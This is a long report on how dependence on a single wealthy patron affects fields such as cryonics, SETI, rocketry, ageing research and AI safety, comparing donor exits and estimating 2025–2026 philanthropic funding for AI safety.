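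McIntyre's next project is better evidence of what a prize can do. He co-founded Nectome to develop the prize-winning method, and the company won a federal grant of about $960,000 to preserve brains for research. A laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) shared in the work. In 2018 the press reported that Nectome was also taking deposits from people who hoped to have their brains preserved at the end of life, by a procedure that would kill them. MIT ended the collaboration within weeks. The technique was acceptable for research but not as a service, which is close to the distinction cryobiologists had drawn in 1982.

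Doctors may be more open to cryonics than professional bodies are. In a survey that Monash University researchers published in May 2026, about 28 per cent of some 330 American physicians thought it somewhat or very plausible that preservation could allow some form of revival. Their median estimate of the chance that a preserved brain would keep enough of what underlies memory and personality was 25.5 per cent. The survey does not support the Cryonics Society's conclusion that "the medical consensus is growing", because it measured opinion only once and most of the physicians did not find revival plausible.

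### A donor who expected to be a patient

Kent funded the laboratories, belonged to Alcor and served on its board. He and Faloon also put $2.1 million into Suspended Animation, a company meant to send teams to dying patients. Platt, who admired him, wrote that everything Kent did ultimately served to improve his own chances of escaping death.

This gave Kent a reason to want honest results, since he might lose his life if they were false. Platt found that Kent welcomed bad news and could not tolerate people hiding it. A donor who only wanted prestige might have been easier to deceive. But a donor who is relying on a method to survive also has reason to hope it works, and so do staff who have signed up to be preserved themselves. An outsider reading their results cannot easily tell whether the desire for honesty or the hope of success influenced them more.

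Alcor's constitution made this harder, because its nine directors elected one another and ordinary members could not remove them. Kent campaigned for months to change that system and failed, then helped to found a rival organisation, CryoCare, in 1993. His money evidently did not give him control of Alcor at that time. After CryoCare stopped providing services in 1999, he rejoined Alcor and later returned to its board, where he again oversaw an organisation that used his laboratories' work.

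The Brain Preservation Prize partly solved the problem of trust, because judges outside the company examined the brains against a standard published in advance. Kent and Faloon's other projects could have used the same safeguard. The Coles study, for instance, would have been more convincing if Fahy had sent samples to a critic such as Bischof without saying which came from the stored brain.

### SETI's quarrel with Congress

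SETI also suffered from ridicule, but eminent scientists defended it. In 1978, Senator William Proxmire gave NASA's small programme a Golden Fleece, his award for wasting public money. NASA had asked for $2 million for the first year of a larger search. *Let's Get SETI Through Congress*, an editorial in the SETI magazine *Cosmic Search*, complained that the appropriations committees in both houses had cut all the money, although the President's science adviser and two other congressional committees had approved it.

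In 1981 Proxmire got Congress to remove SETI's funding for the following year. The astronomer Carl Sagan then persuaded him that the search had scientific merit, and Proxmire dropped his opposition. NASA's *Archaeology, Anthropology, and Interstellar Communication* (2015) describes how Sagan also published a petition in *Science* signed by 70 people, including seven Nobel laureates. Astronomers' official surveys of priorities for the 1980s and 1990s both recommended a search. Cryonics has never had this kind of support.

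Congress cancelled NASA's SETI programme in 1993. Senator Richard Bryan, who had refused to meet its scientists, introduced a last-minute amendment against it on 22 September and said he hoped to end "Martian-hunting season at the taxpayer's expense". The programme took less than 0.1 per cent of NASA's budget, but the historian Stephen Garber, who wrote a book chapter on the politics, thinks its small size was a weakness because it employed few contractors who might have lobbied for it. Congress was also anxious about the deficit, and NASA had just fought hard to save its Space Station. Biologists and astronomers each tended to see SETI as somebody else's subject.

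None of these reasons had anything to do with donors. Private funding had not been very significant before the cancellation, according to Garber, and some of it came from a membership organisation, the Planetary Society. If anything, private money removed the grounds for Bryan's complaint about wasted taxes, because Hewlett and Packard were paying for the SETI Institute's search.

### Eleven grants in 31 years

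Congress formally cut off SETI for only one year. The heading of Scientific American's *NASA Should Start Funding SETI Again* attributes the lack of money since then to a 1993 law, but *NASA Inspector General Audit of the SETI Institute* (2019) describes a one-year prohibition and suggests that confusion about it may have lasted much longer. Fear probably mattered too, since according to Wright, Bryan had let it be known that including SETI in a future budget would put all of NASA's funding at risk. Jill Tarter, the astronomer who had led the science of NASA's search, told Drake in *An interview with alien hunter Jill Tarter* that SETI became "the four-letter S-word" at the agency's headquarters.

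The National Science Foundation (NSF) also put an explicit ban on SETI into its call for research proposals in 1993. Accounts differ on when the ban ended. Centauri Dreams' *SETI and Astrobiology* (2018), summarising a paper by Tarter and others, dates its removal to 2000. In the interview, Tarter credited Representative Lamar Smith with helping, and placed the change around the time Alan Stern left NASA, in 2008. The earlier date fits the grant record better, since the first federal grant on Wright's list began in 2001. Removing the ban did not bring in much money. Tarter said NSF reviewers criticised her group's proposals because a search could not promise a breakthrough within a three-year grant.

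In *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches*, Margot (2026) counts 11 NASA grants for technosignature research between 1994 and 2024, totalling $4,189,577. Adjusted for inflation, the grants were 0.0007 per cent of NASA's funding over the period. Unadjusted, they were about a third of what NASA spent on SETI in 1992 alone.

Other counts are lower or cover different grants. NASA officials told the inspector general in 2019 that the agency had made only three grants in 25 years, worth $1.6 million, for direct searches for electromagnetic signals. Wright's 2019 list had four grants from NASA and five from the NSF. If the lists are comparable, NASA made most of its 11 grants after 2018, when it removed some of the language that had excluded SETI. One went to a team that included Wright. According to Penn State, it was NASA's first external grant to look for technosignatures other than radio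 signals.

In 2020, NASA's programme for research on planets around other stars accepted proposals focused on technosignatures. From 2022, they qualified only if they convincingly showed that they focused on advancing planetary science, which Margot says rules out much of SETI. But refusals only partly explain the small total. Wright (2024) acknowledged in a presentation that NASA was receiving few SETI proposals, and said that unclear rules were putting people off.

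### A null result that means something

SETI has kept more scientific respect than cryonics partly because a search that finds nothing still produces a result. Over ten years, Margot's group at UCLA used the Green Bank telescope to search 70,857 stars for narrowband radio signals. It detected about 106 million and attributed all of them to human technology.

Suppose that a fraction f of stars has a transmitter the search could detect. Let η be the chance that the software notices a detectable signal, and D the fraction of the time that the transmitter points at Earth. The chance of finding nothing around n stars is (1 − fηD)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5 per cent gives the highest value of f that is still reasonably compatible with silence:

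f = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / (ηD), or roughly 3 / (nηD).

Margot's software had a detection efficiency (η) of 0.94. Assuming that transmitters always point at Earth, the search implies that fewer than 6.3 in every 100,000 stars within 20,000 light years have one, which in turn implies a sample of about 50,000 stars within that distance. The limit applies only to the frequencies searched and to transmitters more than 2,000 times as powerful as the old Arecibo radar. If the transmitters pointed at Earth 1 per cent of the time, the limit would be 100 times weaker. The claim is modest, but another team could disprove it by finding enough signals.

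The group also tested its own method by adding 10,000 artificial signals to the data and counting how many the software recovered. When the group imitated a widely used alternative, the recovery rate fell to between 6 and 25 per cent for signals whose frequency drifted quickly. Although donors pay for most of its work, the group published a serious criticism of methods that other searches rely on.

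Cryonics cannot produce a null result of this kind for its main claim, because supporters could reasonably reply to any failed revival that later technology might succeed. But researchers can test whether preservation works, and the donors' laboratories did.

| Sign of standing | Cryonics | SETI |
|---|---|---|
| University posts | Apparently none devoted to it; cryobiologists work on cells and organs | A few, including at Berkeley, Penn State and UCLA |
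| Students | No established training | About 220 on UCLA's course since 2016, but only five American doctorates by 2019 |
| Journals | Papers on organs and brain structure, none reporting revival | Searches that find nothing appear in leading astronomy journals |
| Mainstream allies | Some cryobiologists until about 1970; few since | Nobel laureates and astronomers' official surveys |
| Tests it could fail | Yes for preservation, not yet for revival | Yes, since each search sets a limit that others can check |

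SETI has a real but limited advantage over cryonics. By Wright's count, its entire literature in 2019 contained fewer than 2,000 works, only 66 of which had more than 20 citations, and most people in the field worked on it in their spare time. Margot, Croft and colleagues wrote in *The radio search for technosignatures in the decade 2020–2030* (2019) that the lack of federal funding had "largely destroyed" SETI's research ecosystem of fellowships, teaching and conferences. Wright complained that philanthropy kept the work outside universities, but this does not apply to the UCLA group, which has private donors and teaches a course. About 200 undergraduates and 20 graduate students have taken the course, in which they plan observations, analyse the data and improve the software.

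### When donors become an excuse

The best evidence that donors hurt SETI is a sentence in NASA's 2015 strategy for astrobiology, the study of life in the universe. The strategy stated that traditional SETI was not part of astrobiology and was "currently well-funded by private sources". Tarter and her co-authors objected that an agency should judge a proposal by its scientific value, regardless of who else might fund it. They also thought that separating SETI from astrobiology made no scientific sense. When the Galileo spacecraft flew past Earth, Sagan and colleagues had tested whether its instruments could detect life here, and their evidence included radio signals it picked up.

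The strategy appeared in the year Milner announced his $100 million, but by then NASA had been avoiding SETI for two decades, including years when the field was short of money. When Tarter gave up running the SETI Institute's research in 2012 to seek $2 million a year in funding, NASA was offering only small individual grants. Private wealth therefore cannot explain why NASA left the field, though it did give the agency an easy reason not to come back. Nothing similar happened in cryonics, which had no public programme for donors to replace.

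Kevin Kelly, a former Senate staff member whom Garber interviewed, similarly cited the donors to defend the cancellation itself. SETI's supporters had warned that the work would stop if Congress did not pay for it, and Kelly said Project Phoenix had proved them wrong. But Phoenix replaced only half of NASA's programme.

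## What happened when the donor left

American foundations usually keep funding the research institutions they already support. *Mapping Philanthropic Support of Science* (Shekhtman, Gates and Barabási, 2022) found that 69 per cent of funding relationships continued a year later. Of the 27,390 relationships that had lasted seven years, nearly 90 per cent continued into an eighth. Even at that rate, a group with one patron is in danger, because the risk of the patron leaving accumulates over the years and the group would lose all its funding at once.

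### How long foundations keep giving

American non-profits report their grants on tax forms. Shekhtman and colleagues used the forms filed electronically for 2010–2019 and found 926,124 grants involving research or higher education institutions. They checked how often the same funder supported the same recipient in later years. If funders had chosen recipients at random, only 8 per cent of relationships would have recurred.

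Donors who had given two years in a row had a more than 80 per cent chance of giving again. Fickle donors leave early and those who remain probably meant to stay, so this doesn't prove that donors grow more loyal. Some donors also skip a year and come back.

If a patron has a 90 per cent chance of continuing each year, the chance of ten more years is about 35 per cent, and the patron is more likely than not to leave within seven. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology received grants from 284 foundations in 2019. At the same rate it would lose about 28 in a typical year, and could make up the money from the others or from new donors. A laboratory with one patron would lose nothing until the patron left, and then its whole budget. It might get little warning, since the median grant hardly changed in size even after seven years.

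Patrons who support a single group may be more reliable than this. More than half of the funders with only one scientific recipient gave to it every year, though some may be foundations that universities set up to collect gifts. But the data leave out gifts from individuals, and between 2010 and 2019 the United States had no recession, which might have made many donors stop giving at once.

### Goddard without the Guggenheims

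The Depression cost Goddard nearly all his funding in 1932, soon after his advisory committee had voted to continue it, and no other donor would take over. American Heritage puts the gap at sixteen months. Goddard could wait that long because he had a professorship at Clark University to go back to, but a larger laboratory with salaries to pay could not have. He resumed his flights when the Guggenheims started paying again.

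The Guggenheim grants ended for good in 1941. The Navy then paid Goddard to work on rockets for aircraft take-off, and he stopped his research on rockets that could reach great heights. In 1942 one of his take-off units burned the tail off a Navy seaplane. By early 1945 he was designing pumps for other people's rockets, and he died that August.

### A telescope without running costs

Paul Allen did not abandon the Allen Telescope Array. His gift paid for construction, and the University of California, Berkeley, operated the telescope partly with state money. In 2011 California had a $26 billion deficit and cut its universities' budgets. Berkeley said it could no longer afford to run the array, according to KUNC's *If E.T. Phones, Will We Hear?*

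The head of the SETI Institute told donors on 22 April that the array had gone into "hibernation" that week. Physics Today's *Funding runs out for telescope project designed to seek alien life* (2011) reports that a much smaller staff kept the equipment safe but that it could not be used for normal observations. The Institute considered earning money by tracking orbital debris for the Air Force.

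The timing was also bad for science, because NASA's Kepler telescope had just found dozens of planets that might resemble Earth. The astronomer Jill Tarter wanted to raise $5 million privately to search them for signals.

SETI's two best-known funding crises, in 1993 and 2011, both began when a government stopped paying, so depending on public money can be dangerous too. But Paul Allen's gift did not cover running costs, the same weakness that left the Cincinnati Observatory with a fine telescope and no money to use it. An endowment that pays out 5 per cent a year must hold $20 for every dollar of annual running costs, so a donor who wants a telescope to keep working may need to give far more than it costs to build.

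The array later changed hands, according to Supercluster's *What Has SETI’s Breakthrough Listen Achieved After 10 Years?*, and another rich donor, Franklin Antonio, became essential to it. Andrew Siemion of Breakthrough Listen called him "the primary benefactor of SETI research" there, according to Labroots' *SETI Institute Receives $200m Philanthropic Gift from Franklin Antonio's Estate* (2023). Antonio also worked with the technical team. Cowing (2026), in *A Technosignature Survey Of The Anti-Solar Point*, reports that the SETI Institute has now carried out its largest campaign on the array so far.

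### Ellison stops making grants

Larry Ellison never endowed his medical foundation. He decided each year how much to give, and in 2013 his gift was to cover $53 million in new and continuing grants, according to a newspaper report that Fight Aging! quotes. The foundation then stopped making new awards but kept paying the existing ones. Its Senior Scholar awards lasted up to four years, so some laboratories probably had until about 2017 to find other funding.

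VentureBeat attributed the decision to a "funding crunch", but Ellison was one of the richest people in the world, so he had presumably chosen to give less. The news shocked researchers who relied on the foundation, because federal grants were becoming harder to win. Some of them joined Calico, Google's new ageing research company, which had also hired Cynthia Kenyon, one of the foundation's reviewers.

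Ageing research as a whole did well without Ellison's money. The National Institute on Aging had always been the larger funder, and the field has grown a great deal since. Individual laboratories may have done worse, because the foundation had encouraged scientists to move into the field, and those who came on its money could easily have left when it stopped.

Ellison has since changed direction at his Oxford institute too. Cherwell's *Larry Ellison scales back £10 billion Oxford science initiative* (2025) reports that the institute cut its 10 to 20 projects to a handful, on subjects such as robotics and plant science. A former employee called this "a bait and switch". The institute had also handed over some ventures to outside organisations, including a clinical research network in Africa that the Gates Foundation partly funds. A venture with a second funder is more likely to survive such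 a change.

### Saul Kent's laboratories

Kent's death in 2023 has so far done little visible damage to the research he funded. Biostasis reported that year that his business partner, Bill Faloon, was continuing the work on cryobiology and organ preservation. One of their laboratories, 21st Century Medicine, was still reporting results in 2026. It is less clear how the other, Critical Care Research, has fared.

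It probably helped that the money came from selling dietary supplements, which customers kept buying after one of the owners died. It probably also helped that Faloon had shared the decisions for decades, so nobody had to persuade an heir that the research was worthwhile. But the laboratories now depend on one person instead of two, and Faloon's own departure will be a harder test.

Losing income is more serious for an organisation that stores patients than for a laboratory, because the patients need liquid nitrogen indefinitely. When CryoCare, which Kent had helped to found, stopped operating, other organisations took over its patients, and most of its members went back to Alcor. This worked because Alcor was doing much the same job and was funded by other people.

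### Milner's two projects

Breakthrough Listen continued after its ten-year term ended in July 2025. Yuri Milner had said early on that "this thing can go on forever", according to Inside Philanthropy's *No Aliens Yet, but Breakthrough Listen is Still Fascinating Philanthropy*. In 2026 the University of Oxford advertised for a senior scientist for the programme's searches at Green Bank and Parkes. That November, *Agentic AI Joins the Search for Extraterrestrial Signals* (Cowing, 2026) described a joint project with the SETI Institute to use AI agents in the daily search.

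It is unclear what Milner has promised for the years after 2025, and MacMahon and Czech give no figure for a renewal. The programme may have new money, or it may have spent the first $100 million more slowly than planned. Either way, Milner has not left, so the programme cannot yet show whether a field can survive its patron's departure.

Breakthrough Starshot is closer to a case of a donor leaving. Milner's foundation launched it in 2016 to study whether lasers could push tiny sails to the nearest stars. One of the project's scientists said in 2023 that the team had stopped work for lack of money, according to PetaPixel's *What Happened to the $100 Million Dream to Send Sub-Gram-Sized Cameras* (2024). Benford (2026), in *Starshot Is a Success (Part I)*, writes that the foundation put the project "on hold, paused" in 2024 while it looked for broader support.

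Benford, who led the sail team, insists that nobody cancelled Starshot. In his view, the first phase did its job of looking for problems that would make the idea impossible and checking whether they had credible solutions. He counts about 50 papers, and Centauri Dreams' *Starshot Is a Success (Part II)* (2026) notes that many appeared after the pause.

Benford also concedes that the researchers have moved to other programmes and that a new team would have to relearn much of what they knew. The final report, dated September 2023, remains unpublished, and no other funder has restarted the work. Starshot's papers have survived, but the programme has not by the usual measures, such as whether staff continue the work with another funder's money.

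The programme's cost is disputed. Benford estimates $25 million and calls Scientific American's figure of $4.5 million absurd, because the programme signed 30 contracts over eight years. His estimate is more believable, but he was a participant and did not take it from accounts.

Milner funded both projects, so his temperament alone cannot explain why one continued and the other stopped. Breakthrough Listen could use existing telescopes and produce results every year, while Starshot's next phase needed experiments on the ground and in orbit. Benford puts the cost of the whole early research programme, including the first phase, at $120 million, and the full system would cost far more. Milner may have kept the project he could afford to continue. Breakthrough Listen also had better institutional support. The University of Oxford (2023) took it into its astrophysics department while keeping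 its ties with Berkeley and other partners, whereas Starshot relied on people working under contract.

### What two bequests bought

A bequest can support an organization after its patron dies, but only if the organization keeps some of the money. Barney Oliver's bequest to the SETI Institute in the 1990s, which Wright put at more than $10 million, does not seem to have become a lasting fund. Siemion still holds the chair named after Oliver, according to the University of Oxford. But the SETI Institute's *Financial Statements with Independent Auditor's Report* for the year to September 2022 list only two endowments, which together held $978,822. Both began more than twenty years after Oliver's death. The Institute's investments totaled $1.4 million.

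The Institute therefore either spent Oliver's money or left it with another organization. Spending it may have been right, since SETI badly needed money after NASA withdrew. But evidently not enough remained in 2011 to keep the Allen array running.

Antonio's estate gave the Institute a much larger sum, $200 million, which is twice Milner's original pledge. *$200m Gift Propels Scientific Research in the Search for Life Beyond Earth* (Cowing, 2023) reprints the Institute's announcement. The estate gave a separate $200 million to a summer science programme for school students, which doesn't count as support for SETI.

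An endowment can keep paying out after its donor loses interest, but its income can still fall by half. The Institute's 2022 rules let it spend up to 5 per cent of an endowment's three-year average value each year if the endowment has kept up with inflation, and up to 3 per cent if it has not. If the whole gift became an endowment under those rules, it could pay out $10 million in a year when it had kept up with inflation. If a crash cut the fund to $160 million and it stayed there, the annual limit would eventually fall to $4.8 million.

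The table compares those sums with the Institute's accounts for the year to September 2022, before it announced the gift.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Possible annual income from Antonio's gift | $4.8–10 million |
| The Institute's total spending | $25.1 million |
| Federal grants, almost none of them for SETI | $20.9 million |
| Spending listed as SETI research | $0.77 million |

The Institute said in those accounts that private donors paid for all its SETI work. Most of the $0.77 million was depreciation on equipment, and some of the array's other costs may appear under general science. Even so, Antonio's gift could support far more SETI than the Institute had been doing, though it could not replace the federal grants, which pay mainly for research on planets, stars and the origins of life.

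Some of the money may not be in an endowment. Inside Philanthropy described the gift as partly a cushion to "keep the lights on" and partly a long-term fund, while Government Technology reported that it would permanently endow the Institute's core programmes. Some of the gift is already going to the Allen array.

Antonio also left the money to an institute that studies much more than SETI. Its research director said the gift would affect all its fields. In June 2026 the SETI Institute (2026) announced $1 million in internal grants for ten projects, including studies of Venus's clouds and of whether humpback whales' breath produces electrical signals. None was a search for alien signals. The announcement gives no source for the money, so it may not be Antonio's. Still, a donor who cares about one subject should name it in the will, because nobody can ask what the donor wanted after the donor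 dies.

### Other ways to survive

Governments can provide more money than any bequest, but they decide what it pays for. The Navy hired Goddard for a different purpose, and NASA never resumed its SETI programme after 1993. Ageing research did better because it already had a public funder when Ellison left.

Many small donors are safer than one large donor only if an organisation can keep finding new ones. Shekhtman and colleagues cite a study of online giving in which only 26 per cent of donations recurred a year later. A group that relied on such gifts might have to replace about three-quarters of its donors every year. It would rarely lose them all at once, but it would spend a lot of time asking for money. The SETI Institute has also had to keep raising money. In 2022 it reported that most of the funding for its non-federal work had historically come from the current year's gifts and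 programme income.

From 1999 to 2020, volunteers donated time on their home computers to SETI@home, a Berkeley project that analysed radio data. The team published its findings in 2025, five years after the volunteers' part ended.

Members' fees work well for services that people want for themselves, such as storage at Alcor, but less well for expensive research. In cryonics, Kent and Faloon have paid for most of that research. Companies can keep researchers employed, as Calico did after Ellison stopped funding longevity research, but they may keep the results to themselves.

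Data and trained people can outlast any of these arrangements. MacMahon and Czech think the archive may be Breakthrough Listen's most durable instrument. But somebody has to pay to store it, and nearly half of it is at one centre in Berkeley. If Milner left, a university or observatory would have to take over the archive or choose which parts to keep. The programme is exploring magnetic tape for long-term storage, which might make this easier.

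### The exits compared

| Exit | Cause | Notice | Share of budget lost | Replacement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goddard, 1932 | Depression | Very little | Nearly all | None; the same patron returned | Flights stopped until 1934 or later |
| Goddard, 1941 | Guggenheim grants ended; war work began | Unclear | Nearly all | Navy | High-altitude work stopped |
| Allen array, 2011 | State budget cuts | Donors heard the same week | Berkeley's operating money | New operator; later, Antonio | Hibernation, then revival |
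| Ellison, 2013 | Donor's choice | Existing grants continued | Small for the field, larger for some laboratories | Public money; Calico for some people | Field grew |
| Kent, 2023 | Death | Unclear | Apparently little | Faloon | At least one laboratory still active |
| Starshot, by 2024 | Donor paused funding | Unclear | Apparently all | None so far | Team dispersed; papers remain |
| Breakthrough Listen, 2025 | End of first term | Ten years | None known | Not needed yet | Still running |

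Work was disrupted least where another funder was already supporting it. The National Institute on Aging was funding similar biology when Ellison stopped, and Faloon was funding the same laboratories as Kent. Goddard and Starshot had no comparable second funder. This supports the critics' claim that depending on one donor is dangerous, but more strongly for single groups than for whole fields, since rocketry went on without Goddard and people still study laser-driven sails.

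The evidence is thin, though. A patron stopped paying in only four of these seven cases, not counting Kent's, and two of the four involved Goddard. Ageing research can attract other funders because it might lead to medicines, while few donors want to pay for a probe that would take decades to build and send back data. Some of the apparent effect of having a second funder may therefore come from having a subject that many people want to fund.

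Ellison's exit also did less harm because he honoured grants he had already made. Other patrons could do the same at a known cost by promising a final year or two of support before they leave. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute does this for scientists it stops funding.

These cases probably make survival look more common than it is, because groups that vanish leave fewer papers, websites and former staff willing to talk. Suppose 20 groups lose their patrons and half close. If historians hear about nine of the ten survivors but only three of the ten that closed, they will conclude that 75 per cent survive. Starshot's unpublished report is a small example of how records go missing even for a famous project.

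Tax records could help correct this, because they list a foundation's recipients before anyone knows which will fail. Shekhtman and colleagues have published their data. A researcher could identify the small institutes that received most of their foundation money from one funder in, say, 2012, find those whose funder later stopped giving, and check how many were still operating five years after that.

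## Who pays for alignment research

In 2025, Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, supplied about $400 million of the roughly $554 million that the main philanthropic funders gave to AI safety, the wider field that includes alignment. Its share will probably fall in 2026, largely because there are new donors whose wealth comes from stock in AI companies. These donors could make independent research groups less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna, but the groups' income would then depend more on the value of the companies they study.

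### From MIRI's donors to FTX

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the oldest group in the field, started in 2000 with money from two internet entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins. Later donors included Peter Thiel, who also paid for de Grey's work on ageing, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

The field's main backer, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient), started funding AI safety in 2015, when few other philanthropists were interested. Its *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* quotes its co-founder Holden Karnofsky, who in 2016 put the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years at 10 per cent or more.

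Tallinn remained an independent source of money. Since 2019 he has given through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which made 89 grants worth about $35 million in 2025. He is particularly interested in ways to restrict AI, such as speed limits and off-switches.

In 2022 the field seemed to have found a second very large patron in Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. His foundation launched the FTX Future Fund that February. According to Longterm Wiki's *FTX Future Fund*, the fund made 262 grants worth $132 million in its first four months, including about $32 million for AI safety. At that rate, the fund would have given the field nearly $100 million a year.

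FTX collapsed in November. The staff of its charity, the Future Fund, resigned together and said the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). Longterm Wiki puts the unpaid grants at about $160 million, which is probably too high because that seems to be the total the fund had committed by September, including grants it had already paid.

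Some researchers at leading universities never received the money FTX had promised them, according to a Reuters report summarised by the American Bankruptcy Institute. Others tried to repay their grants before anyone could order them to, because prosecutors had accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from customers. Ellison's scholars kept their existing grants when he stopped making new awards, but FTX's grantees had almost no notice, and some risked losing money they had already received.

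### What Good Ventures stopped funding

In 2024 Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, announced that it would stop funding "a handful of sub-causes", which made up less than 5 per cent of its annual grants and less than 10 per cent of any one focus area. It said that working on so many subjects had stretched its leaders too thin, and that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. It also said that it had made the decision itself rather than leaving it to Open Philanthropy's staff.

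Good Ventures did not publish a list. Commenters on Berger's post *An update from Good Ventures* (2024) named wild animal and invertebrate welfare, and research on "digital minds", or whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. Berger apologised to the grantees for the surprise, and accepted that he and his staff would be somewhat more constrained in what they could fund.

Moskovitz explained in the comments that money was not the main limit. Each unusual grant also used up his attention, energy and political influence, and he felt responsible for what his grantees did. He thought digital minds research might lead people to believe that worries about AI safety depended on machines becoming conscious. He wanted other donors to fund it, and said he would rather give up some potential value than remain responsible for work he was not convinced by.

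A cut of 5 per cent can still be large for those who lose the money. Good Ventures was giving roughly $800 million a year in 2025, so a cut of that size would be $40 million, more than Tallinn's fund gave that year. *Has your organisation lost funding*, a forum discussion, describes the effect on the research group Rethink Priorities. Good Ventures had supported much of the group's work over the previous 18 months through programmes that the funder was leaving. Another foundation agreed to support the group's insect research through 2026, but other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding. The writer also thought, with less certainty, that the group had lost significant money for work on digital minds.

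Oliver Habryka, whose organisation Lightcone Infrastructure runs the discussion forum LessWrong, objected that the policy was closer to a blacklist than a shorter list of priorities. Lightcone could apparently no longer get money from Good Ventures, even though it worked on AI safety, which Good Ventures still wanted to fund. Moskovitz replied that he could not know every grantee and had needed to make broad cuts to reduce the number of areas causing problems.

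Habryka also said that Open Philanthropy had discouraged him from working on Tallinn's fund and on Lightspeed Grants, a project meant to help more donors give to the field. He was a grantee with a grievance, but he was describing his own dealings with the funder. If he is right, the main funder made it harder for the field to find other funders. Another commenter doubted this, because Tallinn could already pay for his own fund. Moskovitz said he was sorry if Open Philanthropy had dissuaded anyone and that he too wanted more donors. When FTX arrived, he wrote, "it felt like plurality was happening", and after it collapsed he became fixated on the problem again.

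Another contributor suggested that grantees rarely find new donors because their grants leave no money for fundraising. A typical grant of $200,000 pays for work that costs about $200,000, whereas a fast-growing business might spend 20 to 60 per cent of its budget on sales and marketing.

In October 2025 Good Ventures partly reversed the policy. It became willing to fund digital minds research again and to consider, case by case, more right-of-centre groups working on AI policy and some research on the long-term future. By then some groups had gone without its funding for over a year, longer than many small organisations could survive on their reserves.

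### Who gives what in 2026

The estimates below, compiled in August 2026, draw on published grants, announcements and job advertisements. They cover AI safety in general, including policy work and training as well as alignment research.

| Funder | Main source of money | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Moskovitz and Tuna; some other donors | $400m | $1bn |
| Longview Philanthropy | Donors it advises | $60m | $350m |
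| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | None | $250m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn | $35m | $30m |
| Macroscopic Ventures | A Swiss non-profit that also invests for profit | $30m | $100m |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10m | $20m |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Several donors | $10m | No estimate |
| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | None | $20m |
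| Three smaller funders | Mixed | $9m | $10m |
| Total | | $554m | $1.78bn |

Coefficient's share was about 72 per cent in 2025. On these forecasts, it would fall to 56 per cent in 2026, and the other funders' combined giving would rise from $154 million to $780 million.

Most of these numbers are rough. The $400 million for Coefficient covers only published grants from two of its funds, one of which may include work on other catastrophic risks. The forecast for Longview doubles what it appeared to have directed by June. The OpenAI Foundation's figure is for what it calls "AI resilience", which includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people.

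The total also counts some money twice. Coefficient funds BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes its own small grants. The Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some grants through another funder on the list. Tallinn and Moskovitz both fund Lightcone Commons, which Habryka announced in 2026. These overlaps are probably too small to change Coefficient's position, but they make the field look slightly less concentrated than it is.

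The estimates exclude the British and American AI safety institutes and the safety teams inside AI companies, which makes Coefficient's share look larger. Coefficient supplies roughly 72 per cent of the philanthropy available to independent groups, not of all the money for alignment research.

Technical research also gets much less than these totals suggest. Open Philanthropy committed about $50 million to technical AI safety projects in 2024. The $36.6 million grant to Redwood Research in November 2025 was equal to nearly three-quarters of that amount. One decision by one funder can therefore change how much a particular kind of research receives.

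### Can Coefficient spend $1 billion on AI safety?

The forecast of $1 billion for Coefficient is hard to reconcile with what Berger has said about its budget. In September 2026 he told Smith that Coefficient was on track to give away $2 billion that year across all causes. According to TNW, $1 billion of that was for the global health charities that GiveWell recommends. If AI safety received the other $1 billion, nothing would be left for farm animals, pandemic preparedness or scientific research.

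Around $500 million seems more likely. Coefficient gave away about $1 billion in 2025, including the $400 million for AI safety. GiveWell's charities received $87 million in 2024, so they may have received about $100 million in 2025. That would leave $500 million for everything else. If those other causes received the same amount in 2026, a $2 billion budget would leave $500 million for AI safety.

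Coefficient's share of the listed total would then be 39 per cent instead of 56. However, its budget may have grown. Berger also said that Coefficient had already spent more than twice as much in 2026 as in the previous year. If he was comparing the first eight months of 2026 with the whole of 2025, Coefficient had already spent more than $2 billion, and $1 billion for AI safety would be possible.

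The gift to GiveWell may also make 2026 a poor guide to later years. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion* reports that the gift replaced an earlier commitment of $175 million and that Coefficient described it as a possible one-off. If GiveWell's share fell back in 2027, Coefficient could double its spending on AI safety without increasing its total budget.

Some of the money that Coefficient directs now comes from donors other than its founders. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy, that these donors provided over $200 million in 2025, about a fifth of the total. Their share had been about 15 per cent in 2024. They give Coefficient some protection if Moskovitz and Tuna change their minds again, but they protect grantees less from Coefficient's mistakes, because the same staff advise all the donors.

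A funder's staff may be harder to replace than its money. Coefficient has about 70 people working on AI safety grants, while the OpenAI Foundation has two people to handle an expected $250 million.

### Coefficient on its own blind spots

Coefficient Giving has said that the field relies on it too much. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), published in October under the organization's old name, said that it and Good Ventures supplied a "concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic funding and that other funders could correct their blind spots. Lewars makes the same argument about dominant funders in general.

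Open Philanthropy's main example was technical research, which it had been slow to expand. It was glad that the Tactical Opportunities Fund had already been supporting some of this work independently. Earlier that year, Open Philanthropy had explained why it had been slow. It had struggled to find senior staff, and its search for an experienced outsider to lead the programme had failed. The results of its earlier technical grants had also disappointed it, and it had not realised quickly enough that better AI models were making such research more useful, for example by letting researchers test predictions about dangerous behaviour on real systems.

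A second large funder might have made up for the delay, or it might have been slow for the same reasons. The Tactical Opportunities Fund is better evidence for having several funders, because it acted sooner, although on a small scale.

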